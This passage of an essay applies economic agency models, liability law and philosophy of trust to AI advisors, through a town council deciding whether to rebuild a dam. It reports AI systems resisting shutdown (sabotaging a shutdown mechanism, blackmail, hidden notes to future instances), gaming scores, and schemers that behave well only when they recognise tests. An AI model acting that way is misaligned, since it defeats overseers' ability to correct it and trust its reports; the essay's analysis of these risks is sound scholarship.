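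The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed situations like this in 1982. If the council believed whatever figure it heard, the advisor would add 0.1. A council that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the advisor would add more, and no exact figure would be credible, though a vaguer statement can be. With a bias of 0.1, the advisor can credibly say no more than whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. The council then spends the midpoint of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the advisor knows that the right amount is exactly 0.3, it would like the council to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers to say "below" if the right amount is lower than 0.3 and "above" if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

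The council's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031. With no advice, it would spend 0.5 and lose 1/12 ≈ 0.083 on average. If it let the advisor decide, it would overspend by 0.1 every time and lose only 0.1² = 0.01. The council does best by letting the advisor decide, even though it knows the advisor is biased, because the decision then uses everything the advisor knows.

The same calculation works for other biases. The number of credible messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1.

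| Advisor's bias | Credible messages | Loss if the client listens and then decides | Loss if the advisor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

In this example, the council does better by handing over the decision than by listening to the advisor as long as the bias is below about 0.29. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the advisor cannot credibly tell the council anything. Wouter Dessein studied this choice between delegation and communication in 2002. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies his work to AI. In its summary, transferring control is safe when the advisor's preferences are close enough to the client's.

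*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the Crawford–Sobel model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models. The model fits reasonably well because AI advisors usually give their advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a reporting rule beforehand. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied an AI that can commit to one. In the dam example, the council would have to guess which sections of the embankment need rebuilding, and the AI would want it to guess "rebuild" as often as possible. A rational council cannot lose on average by listening, since it could always ignore the advice. But Yachbes and Tardos proved that the AI can increase the average number of sections the council gets right by at most half. If the condition of each section is independent of the others, the council gains nothing. This holds even if the AI chooses, among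 the strategies that suit it equally well, the one that helps the council most.

### When the client does not know the bias

Both models assume that the client knows what the advisor wants. A council that hires an engineer from a construction company has a fair idea of how her advice might be biased, but it may have little idea how training has shaped an AI system's advice.

Suppose that nine advisors in ten want exactly what the council wants, and that one in ten wants to overspend by the cost of a whole dam. The council cannot tell them apart. The average bias is still 0.1, but the expected loss from handing over the decision is now

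0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.1.

This is ten times the loss with a known bias of 0.1 and worse than taking no advice. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a small chance of a large bias adds far more to the council's loss than a small, known bias does.

The council can still protect itself by limiting what the advisor may spend. The calculation assumes a limit of twice the cost of a new dam. If the council lowers the limit to the cost of one dam, the worst a biased advisor can do is rebuild every time. The expected loss then falls to 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033, so handing over the decision is again better than ignoring the advisor.

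The council does better still if it keeps the decision, follows any recommendation up to 0.76, and spends 0.76 whenever the advisor recommends more. An unbiased advisor then has no reason to lie, while a biased one always asks for the maximum. The limit is 0.76 because that is the average right amount across all cases where the council hears a figure at or above the limit, including those with biased advisors. The expected loss is about 0.019. Uncertainty about the bias therefore reverses the advice to hand over the decision, but the new advice isn't specific to AI. A patient who has heard that one surgeon in ten recommends surgery to every patient might reason the same way.

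This still requires the council to know the odds. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either study a problem, which takes effort, or let an AI decide, and who may be wrong about how closely the AI's choices match their own. Such mistakes distort the decision to delegate. If the council wrongly put the share of biased advisors at one in a hundred, it would expect to lose only 0.01 by delegating, and would delegate when it should have kept the decision.

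### Delegating some decisions and keeping others

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a client who is uncertain about the advisor's values and accuracy. They first work out when the client should be willing to hand over any decision, whatever it is.

If client and advisor share the same values, the condition is called *total trust*. For every quantity and every *t*, if the client learns that the advisor expects the quantity to be at least *t*, the client must come to expect the same. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever the client would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the advisor believes and wants, the advisor must prefer that action too. Otherwise, the client might hand over a choice between two actions on which they disagree. Few clients could claim that any engineer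 meets this condition, let alone an AI system.

The condition becomes much weaker when the client delegates only certain decisions. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and a 40% chance when it is certain to stay dry. A client who knows nothing about the weather should let this forecaster decide whether to accept any simple bet on rain, even though the two would disagree about some bets. On a wet day, the forecaster will turn down a bet that needs a 90% chance of rain to be worthwhile, but the client would have taken it if she had known that a 60% forecast meant certain rain.

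A biased advisor can still be a bad choice for a narrow task. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice must decide whether to open it and take the contents. On her own she always opens it and makes 2 on average. If she lets Bob decide for her, he can first rule out one of the wrong values. If he valued the contents as she does, her average would rise to 2.33. But half the time he values them at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. Her average is then about 1.92, because the harm from his bias slightly outweighs the benefit of his information.

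In a second example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would lose money on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut and makes nothing. Bob can again rule out one wrong value, but he judges gains and losses by their square roots, so for him a loss of $400 is only four times as bad as a loss of $25. An advisor with Alice's values would make her about $29 per box, and Bob makes her about $23. She should hire him for any fee below about $23, despite the misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50, which is more than Bob makes her, but they still recommend delegation because their scoring method also counts the losses he avoids.

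They add a third consideration, which they call *reach*: an advisor may have options that the client lacks. Their example includes two valuable boxes that only Bob can open, so Alice might profitably delegate to him even if he is no better informed than she is. An AI system that could get quotes from every contractor in the country might help the council in the same way, even if it knew no more about concrete than the council did. Greater reach can also give an advisor access to much worse options.

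A council could act on this by letting an AI system choose where to drill the next boreholes, while still deciding for itself whether to rebuild. It might also learn from experience which decisions to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues report that this kind of learning works in preliminary simulations, but they expect it to help less as the stakes rise. Trial and error is acceptable for placing boreholes but too dangerous for judging whether a dam will collapse.

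### What the standard models leave out

In 2020, Carlier and Davidson examined Hanson's argument and asked Christiano whether his forecast implied enormous agency rents. He said that AI systems would earn rents of an ordinary size, and that most of the harm would come later, from what they did with the influence they had accumulated. Economists' measures of agency rent do not cover that later harm. If a worker buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the gun does not count as part of the rent. Hanson was unconvinced, and told Christiano that machines that subtly manipulate people while seeming to help them are clearly an agency problem.

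Carlier and Davidson then looked for models in which the client is less intelligent than the agent. After an extensive search, and conversations with several contract theorists, they found two. Economists more often study the opposite case, in which a company exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with. Hanson had told Christiano that models with a limited client and a perfectly rational agent do exist, and that they show no huge increase in rents. If there are only a few such models, they cannot support a very general conclusion. (Carlier and Davidson did not describe how they searched, as one reader complained, so the true number may be higher.)

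A deeper difficulty is that economists nearly always assume the client knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops an effective catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A client who knew about the catalyst would forbid it, so a model in which the client knows every possible action rules out this kind of accident by assumption. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about rationality. A perfectly rational client would never delegate if it expected to lose by it, so the standard models cannot represent the harm that worries Christiano.

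Hanson replied that clients in ordinary agency relationships are unaware of many things. He argued that if existing models missed something important by ignoring this, economists could have become well known by adding it. Carlier and Davidson thought economists would learn little from models that included unawareness, because the disaster follows almost immediately once the model includes the catalyst. Hanson responded that economists find supply and demand useful even though its conclusions also follow quite directly from its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson granted that unawareness on the scale of Russell's example would be a break with past experience, which counts somewhat against it, but thought it would follow naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

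Their third objection was that agency models are brittle. Each one describes a very specific relationship, and a small change in the assumptions can change the conclusion. The examples of the leak and the biased advisor show this. Making the careless search more successful quadrupled the rent, and uncertainty about the bias turned delegation from the best choice into the worst. Hanson dismissed the objection, saying that there were thousands of critiques of economics like this and that people could make the same complaint about theory in any field. A reader retorted that physicists can send a probe to a planet millions of miles away, whereas applied economics is largely guesswork. Hanson has a point that brittleness alone does not show that AI is an exception, but it weakens his inference that rents from AI will be modest because they are modest in models of other relationships.

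Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable as long as AI systems are about as intelligent as people, and said people would stop using AI systems if they could not enforce contracts with them. One reader doubted that people would notice in time. Another said that legal contracts are irrelevant because developers will delegate to AI systems by setting their motivations directly, and a system already motivated to do the job needs no enforcement. This is true if training produces the motivations that developers intended, but that is part of what the two sides disagree about.

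### The fate of child monarchs

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, answered Hanson's example with real monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the main administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argued that economists find modest agency problems because they study places where strong institutions punish flagrant betrayal. He did not think people could count on being able to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems.

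Hanson answered that lawyers and political scientists use the same theory as economists, and that some of it does not assume enforceable contracts. He also said that a few betrayals hardly show that agency problems are larger when agents are smarter, and he seems to be right about this. As another reader observed, the useful comparison is between the rates at which advisors depose children and adults. Armstrong noted that many adult rulers lost their thrones in the same way, which suggests that the ministers' power mattered more than their advantage in intelligence over the monarch. His cases are therefore better evidence about institutions than about differences in intelligence. A town council that can sue its advisor is much safer than Edward V was, so Hanson's argument is stronger for advisors that courts can control.

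Christiano had a different objection to the example. Even if the child's ministers are loyal, the king next door may get much smarter ones. To keep up, the child must defer to his advisors on more and more questions he can no longer follow. Both rulers may then lose influence, although each had good reason to want better advice. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors are both worse off because the agents they can hire have become more capable.

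### Models designed for AI

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI whose goal is either to help its client or to hurt it. The client doesn't know which, and controls only how much information to give the AI.

Suppose that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The client gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats in error, so without further information it should treat nobody. It tells the AI about a characteristic that 40% of patients have and asks how this relates to the treatment. At best, the treatment works for exactly the patients with the characteristic, and the AI says so. The client then gains an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile AI says that the treatment works for nobody with the characteristic and for two thirds of the others. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report matches the overall success rate in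 the client's own records. The client then treats the 60% without the characteristic, none of whom benefit, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the client should use the AI only if it were more than 60% confident that the AI was on its side.

The client can limit the damage by giving the AI less information. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the characteristic separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause the client to treat at most 1% of patients in error, though it can also do less good. Fudenberg and Liang show that the best compromises generally involve characteristics that single out small groups. When about half of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI can mislead the client about more of them, because it can recommend treatment for the 99% as plausibly as for the 1%.

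In a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues, the client tests the AI repeatedly without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI has an imperfect memory and the client can run enough tests, a misaligned system will either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection. The client then does as well as with an aligned system. A human engineer would remember earlier tests and might well resent them, so the client of an AI may have a safeguard that the client of a human expert lacks.

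In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether markets would restrain misaligned AI without supervision. In his model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which can use it for productive work or divert it to something that only improves their scores, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agents care about both their scores and profits. If they all divert more capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining productive work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop diverting capacity.

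Diversion also increases the chance of a disaster that would affect every company. Pinter assumes that the disaster would destroy profits but not affect the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes honest work less attractive to them. This can outweigh the effect of wages, and the economy may then settle into either low or high diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the quantities in his model, their central estimates implied low diversion, though estimates from AI models are only slight evidence.

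Christiano's influence-seekers also have a counterpart in recent economics. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies populations of AI agents that change over time, and finds that populations that start out altruistic eventually lose their altruism. It calls this kind of failure "not fundamentally different" from the way rent extraction and empire-building already shape business.

These models answer some of Carlier and Davidson's objections but not the one about unawareness. Fudenberg and Liang's client knows every lie the AI could tell without contradicting the records, and Pinter's owners know their AI agents' preferences exactly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) goes further by assuming that the designer knows neither the AI's preferences nor its capabilities. The designer offers a schedule of rewards that depends on what the AI reports about itself. The paper also raises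 the question of what an AI system's preferences are, if it has any. The word "preferences" may only be shorthand for coherent behaviour, in which case remedies that use rewards can still work if the system's behaviour responds to them.

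## The case that safeguards built for people lose their grip on an AI

Many safeguards on human experts depend on facts about people. A bonus affects what an advisor does only if the advisor wants it, a malpractice suit deters an engineer who would mind losing her savings, and a reference is useful because people tend to treat one client much as they treated the last. These facts are so familiar that contracts don't mention them. The strongest case that trusting AI advisors is different in kind is that some of these facts may not hold for AI systems. The safeguards that depend on them would then fail, however strictly clients applied them.

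### Familiar problems in a new advisor

Kolt agrees with the economists that the problems are old. Besides hidden information and disloyalty, he discusses systems that delegate work to other systems, or even people, that the client never chose. He also expects instructions to leave gaps that the system has to fill. In his running example, a user tells a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website, which customers or what kind of marketing.

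Courts have had centuries to develop rules for human agents in this position. Agents must interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes ask when in doubt, and tell their clients whatever they know that the clients would want to hear. Kolt borrows these rules as principles for AI. (He does not claim that AI systems are agents in law. The standard American summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.)

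The duty to disclose is harder to apply to an AI system than to a person. Suppose Hale, the engineer who told the council to rebuild its dam, knew about a blocked drain and left it out of his advice. To find out what he knew, a court could read his notebook and question him under oath. To hold an AI system to the same duty, the court would have to establish what the system knew, which Kolt describes as an open scientific question.

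### Paying an advisor that has no use for money

Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties would influence an AI system as they influence people. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps train a system to care about it, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. A system that wanted a bonus for finding leaks in a dam would also have a reason to report leaks that weren't there. The philosopher Matthew Oliver makes a similar point, that developers would be creating the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

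Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI systems frequently fail from a lack of competence rather than motivation. This is a weaker argument for a difference between AI systems and people, since a bonus doesn't make an incompetent engineer competent either.

An advisor's lack of self-interest can also be viewed more optimistically. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, points out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can ostensibly design an AI system to have no reason to shirk. In the example of the leak, the council had to offer a bonus of at least 33.3 because a careful search cost the advisor 10. If a careful search is no burden to the system, the necessary bonus and the agency rent are both zero.

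Hadfield and Koh say that developers cannot be sure what their systems are optimising for. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Developers can influence an AI system's behaviour far more directly than an employer can influence an engineer's, but with side effects they do not foresee.

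### Watching an advisor that outpaces its client

Kolt grants that nobody has ever monitored an expert completely. A client who could check everything would hardly need the expert. AI systems make monitoring harder because they work at a speed and scale people can't match, and because they sometimes do things no person would have thought of. An AI system might run four thousand versions of the seepage calculation overnight, and a human reviewer would need a day to check each one. Kolt also cites three legal scholars who see something circular in asking people to supervise systems built to outperform people.

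One answer is to have other AI systems do the monitoring. Kolt calls this promising but possibly perilous, since the monitors may have the same faults as the systems they check. If having monitors leads people to rely on AI more, an undetected failure could do more damage. He also notes that monitoring only identifies bad conduct, so someone still has to act on it.

On the other hand, AI systems can keep much better records than people do. Kolt notes that a system can log every step automatically, and that its developers can read the intermediate reasoning it writes while working. Nobody has a similar record of what Hale was thinking during his afternoon at the dam. However, a model's written reasoning may mislead, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. It can also run to thousands of words for a single action.

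### Punishing the system or the company behind it

When monitoring does uncover bad advice, a client can dismiss the expert, seek a legal penalty or damage the expert's reputation. Kolt doubts that any of these transfers easily to an AI system. Dismissal may be disruptive if the system is running something important, such as the gates of the reservoir, and a capable system might resist. Hadfield and Koh mention experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and in which Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Fines, prison and disgrace wouldn't deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Developers might try to make it value its freedom, but then it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

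The natural reply is to punish the company. Employers already answer for what their staff do at work, and some courts have been quick to treat AI systems in a similar way. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal faced the question after Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the issue of their ticket. It linked to a web page with the correct policy, which excluded claims after travel. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Air Canada never explained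 how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. The AI summaries at the top of Google's search results had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google might have escaped liability if it had only listed pages where someone else made the accusation, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong (Updated)* (2026).

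A client can also get money back without going to court. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, which it had prepared partly with a language model. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government had hired Deloitte, so Deloitte was responsible for the report whatever tools its staff had used.

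Courts sometimes rule against the user. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user who asked an AI app about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. When the user objected, the app insisted it was right, promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. The court held that the app's promise did not bind the company, which had to take reasonable measures to make the app accurate but did not have to guarantee its answers.

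A town council would therefore be in a stronger position if it hired a firm that used AI than if it consulted a general-purpose AI system directly, at least before a court that reasoned like the one in Hangzhou. Legislators may change this. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several American senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable when people misuse it or it causes harm such as rogue cyberattacks.

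Even then, deciding who should pay may be difficult. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and AI systems often surprise their developers. Under ordinary agency law, a client is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts independently, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI system less. Kolt would prefer to base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate for it.

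The mistakes in Canada, Australia and China were all easy to verify once somebody looked. A fare policy, a campus address and a list of books are much simpler to check than a recommendation to rebuild a dam. Liability is also limited when the party with something to lose doesn't know why the advice was given, a problem these cases do not show. If Hale leaves out the blocked drain, he knows about the omission and fears losing his licence. If his firm is liable instead, it can threaten to dismiss him. A company that sells an AI system also has plenty to lose, but it may know no more than the council about why the system recommended rebuilding. Liability gives the company a good reason to test and retrain the system, but gives the system itself no reason to mention the drain.

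### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars propose holding AI systems to a fiduciary standard, as lawyers and trustees are. Kolt explains that in human relationships, the duty of loyalty forbids agents from profiting at their clients' expense, helping the other side in a transaction, competing with their clients, or misusing clients' confidential information. He finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI systems pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them want to profit, and a system might, for example, use a client's confidential information to write personalised advertising.

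The proposals Kolt collects include duties to put the user's interests first, disclose possible conflicts of interest and keep secrets. A court could also presume that a system was disloyal unless someone explained how its actions served the user.

These duties would work reasonably well when the company has a conflict of interest, for example if the developer of the council's AI system had accepted money from a construction firm. They would work less well against a bias that arose by accident in training, because there would be no payment to discover. Kolt acknowledges that turning loyalty into something an AI system can follow is, on some level, the alignment problem. Even if the law required loyalty, developers would still have to work out how to achieve it.

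It is also unclear to whom the system should be loyal. Kolt imagines two AI agents from the same company negotiating a price on behalf of rival customers. The council might discover that the system it consulted about the dam had also drafted the contractor's bid. Kolt does not want the system to be completely loyal to its user, because that could harm other people, such as the farmers who irrigate from the reservoir. Trustees already balance the interests of several beneficiaries, but the more people a system is supposed to serve, the harder it is to say when it has betrayed one of them.

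### Offering an AI something it wants

If an AI system turns out to have aims of its own, people might bargain with it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system with no rights has little to lose by turning against people who could shut it down. If it could trade with them and keep what it earned, it might gain more from peace than from conflict. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has explored narrower deals, in which a developer compensates a system for revealing that its aims differ from the intended ones.

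To see how such a deal could work, suppose an AI system secretly wants something worth 100 to it and has a 5% chance of getting it by staying quiet. Silence is then worth 5. If the developer offers a reward of 10 for a confession, and the system thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer will keep its word, confessing is worth 6, so the system should confess. But if its chance of success were 50%, silence would be worth 50, and the developer would have to offer more than 83. Such deals therefore require the smallest rewards when the system is unlikely to get what it wants by other means and the developer has a record of keeping its promises.

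Kolt's worry about creating conflicts of interest applies less to these proposals, because they are meant for systems that already have such conflicts. But the developer has to find out what the system wants, if it wants anything stable. A system that says what people seem to want to hear might confess to aims it does not have. Hadfield and Koh discuss the related idea of giving AI systems legal personhood, as companies have, so that they could be sued in their own name. A court would need to be able to seize assets that belonged to the system, and losing them would deter only a system that wanted them.

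### The child who inherits a company

Kolt's remedies mostly concern an advisor the client already has. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI researcher Cotra (2021) asked how the client could choose a good one. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Without résumés or references, the child can judge candidates only by whatever interview or trial period they can devise.

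Cotra divided the applicants into three types. *Saints* sincerely want to help. *Sycophants* do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. *Schemers* want control of the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but would not know which plan was best. Hiring the applicant whose decisions were most like an eight-year-old's would ruin the company. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a while and judge the results. A Saint would do well in this trial, but so would a Sycophant who knew how to make the results look good and a Schemer who was waiting to get the job.

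The child stands for the people who train AI systems. They can learn little from training scores about why a system gives its answers. Cotra illustrated this with "thneebs", an invented class of objects. If every example of a thneeb is red and has the same shape, most people will assume that the shape matters, whereas a neural network will usually go by the colour. Both rules fit every example. Similarly, an AI system trained on engineers' ratings might learn to give correct advice about dams or to give advice that engineers rate highly, and the two are indistinguishable as long as the engineers are right.

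If Saints and Schemers pass a test equally often, the formula that Goldman used for second opinions multiplies the odds that a candidate is a Saint rather than a Schemer by 1 for each pass. Even a thousand passes would leave the child exactly as confident as before the interviews.

Employers and medical schools also judge people by what they do, but they start out knowing a lot about people in general. People have long experience of other people, and know roughly how common swindlers are and how hard it is to keep up a pretence for years. They also share most human motives. None of this is much help with a new AI system, whose motives, as Cotra says, could be as hard to anticipate as an alien's. When behaviour cannot distinguish the candidates, an evaluator has to rely on prior expectations, and for AI systems people have little to base them on.

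Cotra also described the optimists' replies. AI systems may not have long-term goals at all, in which case comparing them to job applicants is misleading. Honesty may be the simplest thing for training to produce, so a system that answers honestly when people can check would also do so when they can't. Developers might reward systems for exposing one another, or practise on weaker systems and fix problems as they arise. These are largely predictions about how training will turn out, and the analogy cannot refute them. A developer is also less helpless than the child, who cannot rerun the same trial or look inside an applicant's head.

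*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a positive assessment of how well current models are aligned but expresses serious concern about later ones. It argues that alignment would be relatively easy if the only task were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. Models that scheme are much harder to align because they behave well whenever anyone is looking.

### An advisor who is better at everything

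Hale knows more than the councillors about dams, but they may know more than he does about money, local politics and people, which helps them judge him indirectly. A councillor who is an accountant can see from his firm's accounts that it needs the rebuilding contract, and another may notice when he avoids a question. If they still have doubts, they can ask Moreno, who knows as much about dams as Hale does.

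The council would lose all this help at once if an AI system surpassed people in every field. The system could understand the accounts better than the accountant, and word its advice more skilfully than the councillors could interpret it. No human engineer could audit its work or testify against it. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* observes that, as far as anyone knows, nothing vastly more capable than humans in the relevant ways has ever existed. Any safeguard might stop working once such a system existed.

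The council could still ask the system to predict next month's seepage, which anyone can check against a gauge, and it could restrict what the system is allowed to do. Even if the system were better than people in every field, its lead might be small, and an engineer slightly worse than the system could still catch many of its mistakes. The argument is strongest for a hypothetical system so far ahead that no group of experts could follow its reasoning even with plenty of time.

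### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a thousand towns with old dams each consult a different engineer, and each engineer has a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice. If the engineers' mistakes are independent, about ten towns will get dangerous advice, and almost certainly no more than thirty will. Now suppose all the towns consult the same AI system, which has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes its advice on old dams dangerous. The expected number of towns getting dangerous advice is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that all do.

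Hadfield and Koh warn that correlated mistakes of this sort do not cancel out across an economy. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock markets lost about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Shared flaws also weaken insurance as a safeguard. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London now offers insurance for businesses that face claims over faulty AI. An insurer can easily cover ten bad dams a decade, but might go bankrupt if it had to pay for a thousand at once.

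Engineers also share mistakes, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same building codes. A flaw shared by copies of an AI is easier to correct, because once the developer finds it, an update can reach every town within days, whereas retraining a profession may take years.

### Asking the same advisor a thousand times

Because developers can copy an AI system, clients can test it in ways they can't test a person. The council could give its file on the dam to a thousand fresh copies of the system, each run independently. If 620 recommend rebuilding and 380 recommend a repair, the council learns that the recommendation in the confident report it first received depended partly on chance.

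The test becomes more useful if the council changes something that should not affect the answer. Suppose 500 copies get a file saying the mayor has promised voters a new dam, and the other 500 get the same file except that it says she has promised to avoid new debt. If 70% of the first group recommend rebuilding but only 40% of the second do, the system is fitting its advice to what the council wants to hear. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points.

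The council can't do this with Hale, who would remember the first file when he read the second. Hiring a thousand different engineers would show how much engineers in general flatter their clients, but not how much Hale does. This difference also makes it easy for clients to stage temptations for an AI system. The council could add a fake email in which a contractor offers the system's developer a share of the profits from a new dam, then see whether the recommendations change.

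Repetition has limits even when the system is not trying to hide anything. If training has given the system a false belief about earth dams, a thousand copies will repeat the same mistake, and their agreement will look reassuring. The council also has to guess what might be influencing the advice, because a test that varies the mayor's promises will not reveal a preference for concrete.

A system that can recognise tests causes a more serious problem. Suppose that a Schemer slants its advice in 1% of the cases where it thinks nobody is testing it. If it can't recognise tests, a thousand of them will catch it at least once with a probability of

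1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that something about the test, such as a fake email that looks too convenient, reveals that it is a test. All the copies are equally good at noticing this, so if one does, they probably all do. The probability of catching the Schemer then falls to about 50%, and running a million tests would not raise it. A council that initially put the chance that the system was a Schemer at 50% should still put it at one in three after a thousand clean results. If the chance of recognition were 90%, the council's estimate should fall only to 47%.

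Cotra expected training to favour this ability, because a system that understands its own situation will do better at many complicated tasks. Copies might also find ways to communicate. Hadfield and Koh report that during safety testing Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself when it expected to lose its memory. The council can make its tests harder to recognise by using its real file and varying only small details. Developers can also audit their models for hidden aims.

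Inspecting a system's internals might reveal a Schemer that behaved perfectly in every test, and an employer has no equivalent way to check an engineer. But the method is still immature. Kolt says that research on how language models work has focused on "toy models" much smaller than commercial ones, though the studies he cites are from 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since examined much larger models. Inspection also depends on the company's cooperation, because outsiders can usually see little of how it trained and tested the system. The council can run the repeated-question test without that cooperation, for the price of a thousand answers.

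### Which differences are differences in kind

The speed of AI systems is a difference of degree, since the council can hire more reviewers or give them other software to help. Shared flaws are also a difference of degree, because towns can spread the risk by consulting different systems and some human engineers. Having no one to sue would be a difference in kind, but courts and legislators can remove it, and in some countries they have started to.

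The first of two better candidates is that nobody can deter the advisor itself. Hale's fear of losing his licence gives him a reason to disclose what he alone knows, and a stiffer penalty strengthens that reason. With an AI system, the penalty falls on a company that may not know what the system left out. Increasing the penalty makes the company search harder but doesn't make the system disclose more. This would change if the system had stable wants that people could satisfy, as the proposals for bargaining with AI assume.

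The other candidate is the difficulty of inferring motives from behaviour. More trials cannot distinguish a Saint from a Schemer that recognises every trial, and people lack the background knowledge about AIs that makes this risk tolerable with human advisors. It remains only a candidate because nobody knows whether training produces Schemers, and because better inspection of a system's internals could supply the missing evidence about its motives.

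An AI that is more able than human experts in every field differs from them only in degree as long as some group of people could check its work, given enough time and help. The difference would become one of kind if no group could, because hiring more reviewers would then achieve nothing.

The ability to copy an AI system is a difference in kind that favours its client. The council can get a thousand independent answers from copies of the system, each given without any memory of the others, which it couldn't get from Hale at any fee. It can therefore measure the system's tendency to flatter it more precisely than it could ever measure Hale's, provided that the system doesn't detect the test.

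## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Hale would betray the council if he took a bribe from a contractor, but the council could only be disappointed by a faulty pressure gauge. Many philosophers conclude that an AI system, like the gauge, can only be relied on, however good its advice.

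### Thick and thin trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, arranges accounts of trust on a scale from thick to thin. Baier's is among the thickest, because she holds that people who trust depend on somebody's goodwill. Karen Jones, also at this end, describes a trustworthy person as one who sees others' counting on her as a reason to do what they expect. At the thin end, Philip Nickel's (2013) account allows people to trust machines. He holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it.

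Suppose the council acts on an AI system's report because the system has a good record and comes with a written guarantee. On Nickel's account, this may well count as trust. Baier would call it trust only if the system had goodwill for the council to depend on. Baier and Nickel could still agree about how likely the report is to be right, so the council can't decide what to do by choosing between their definitions.

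The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that one form of trust is just an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. Koskinen replies that whether people can have this attitude towards an instrument is a separate question from whether a responsible scientist is justified in relying on it.

### Why scientists have to trust one another

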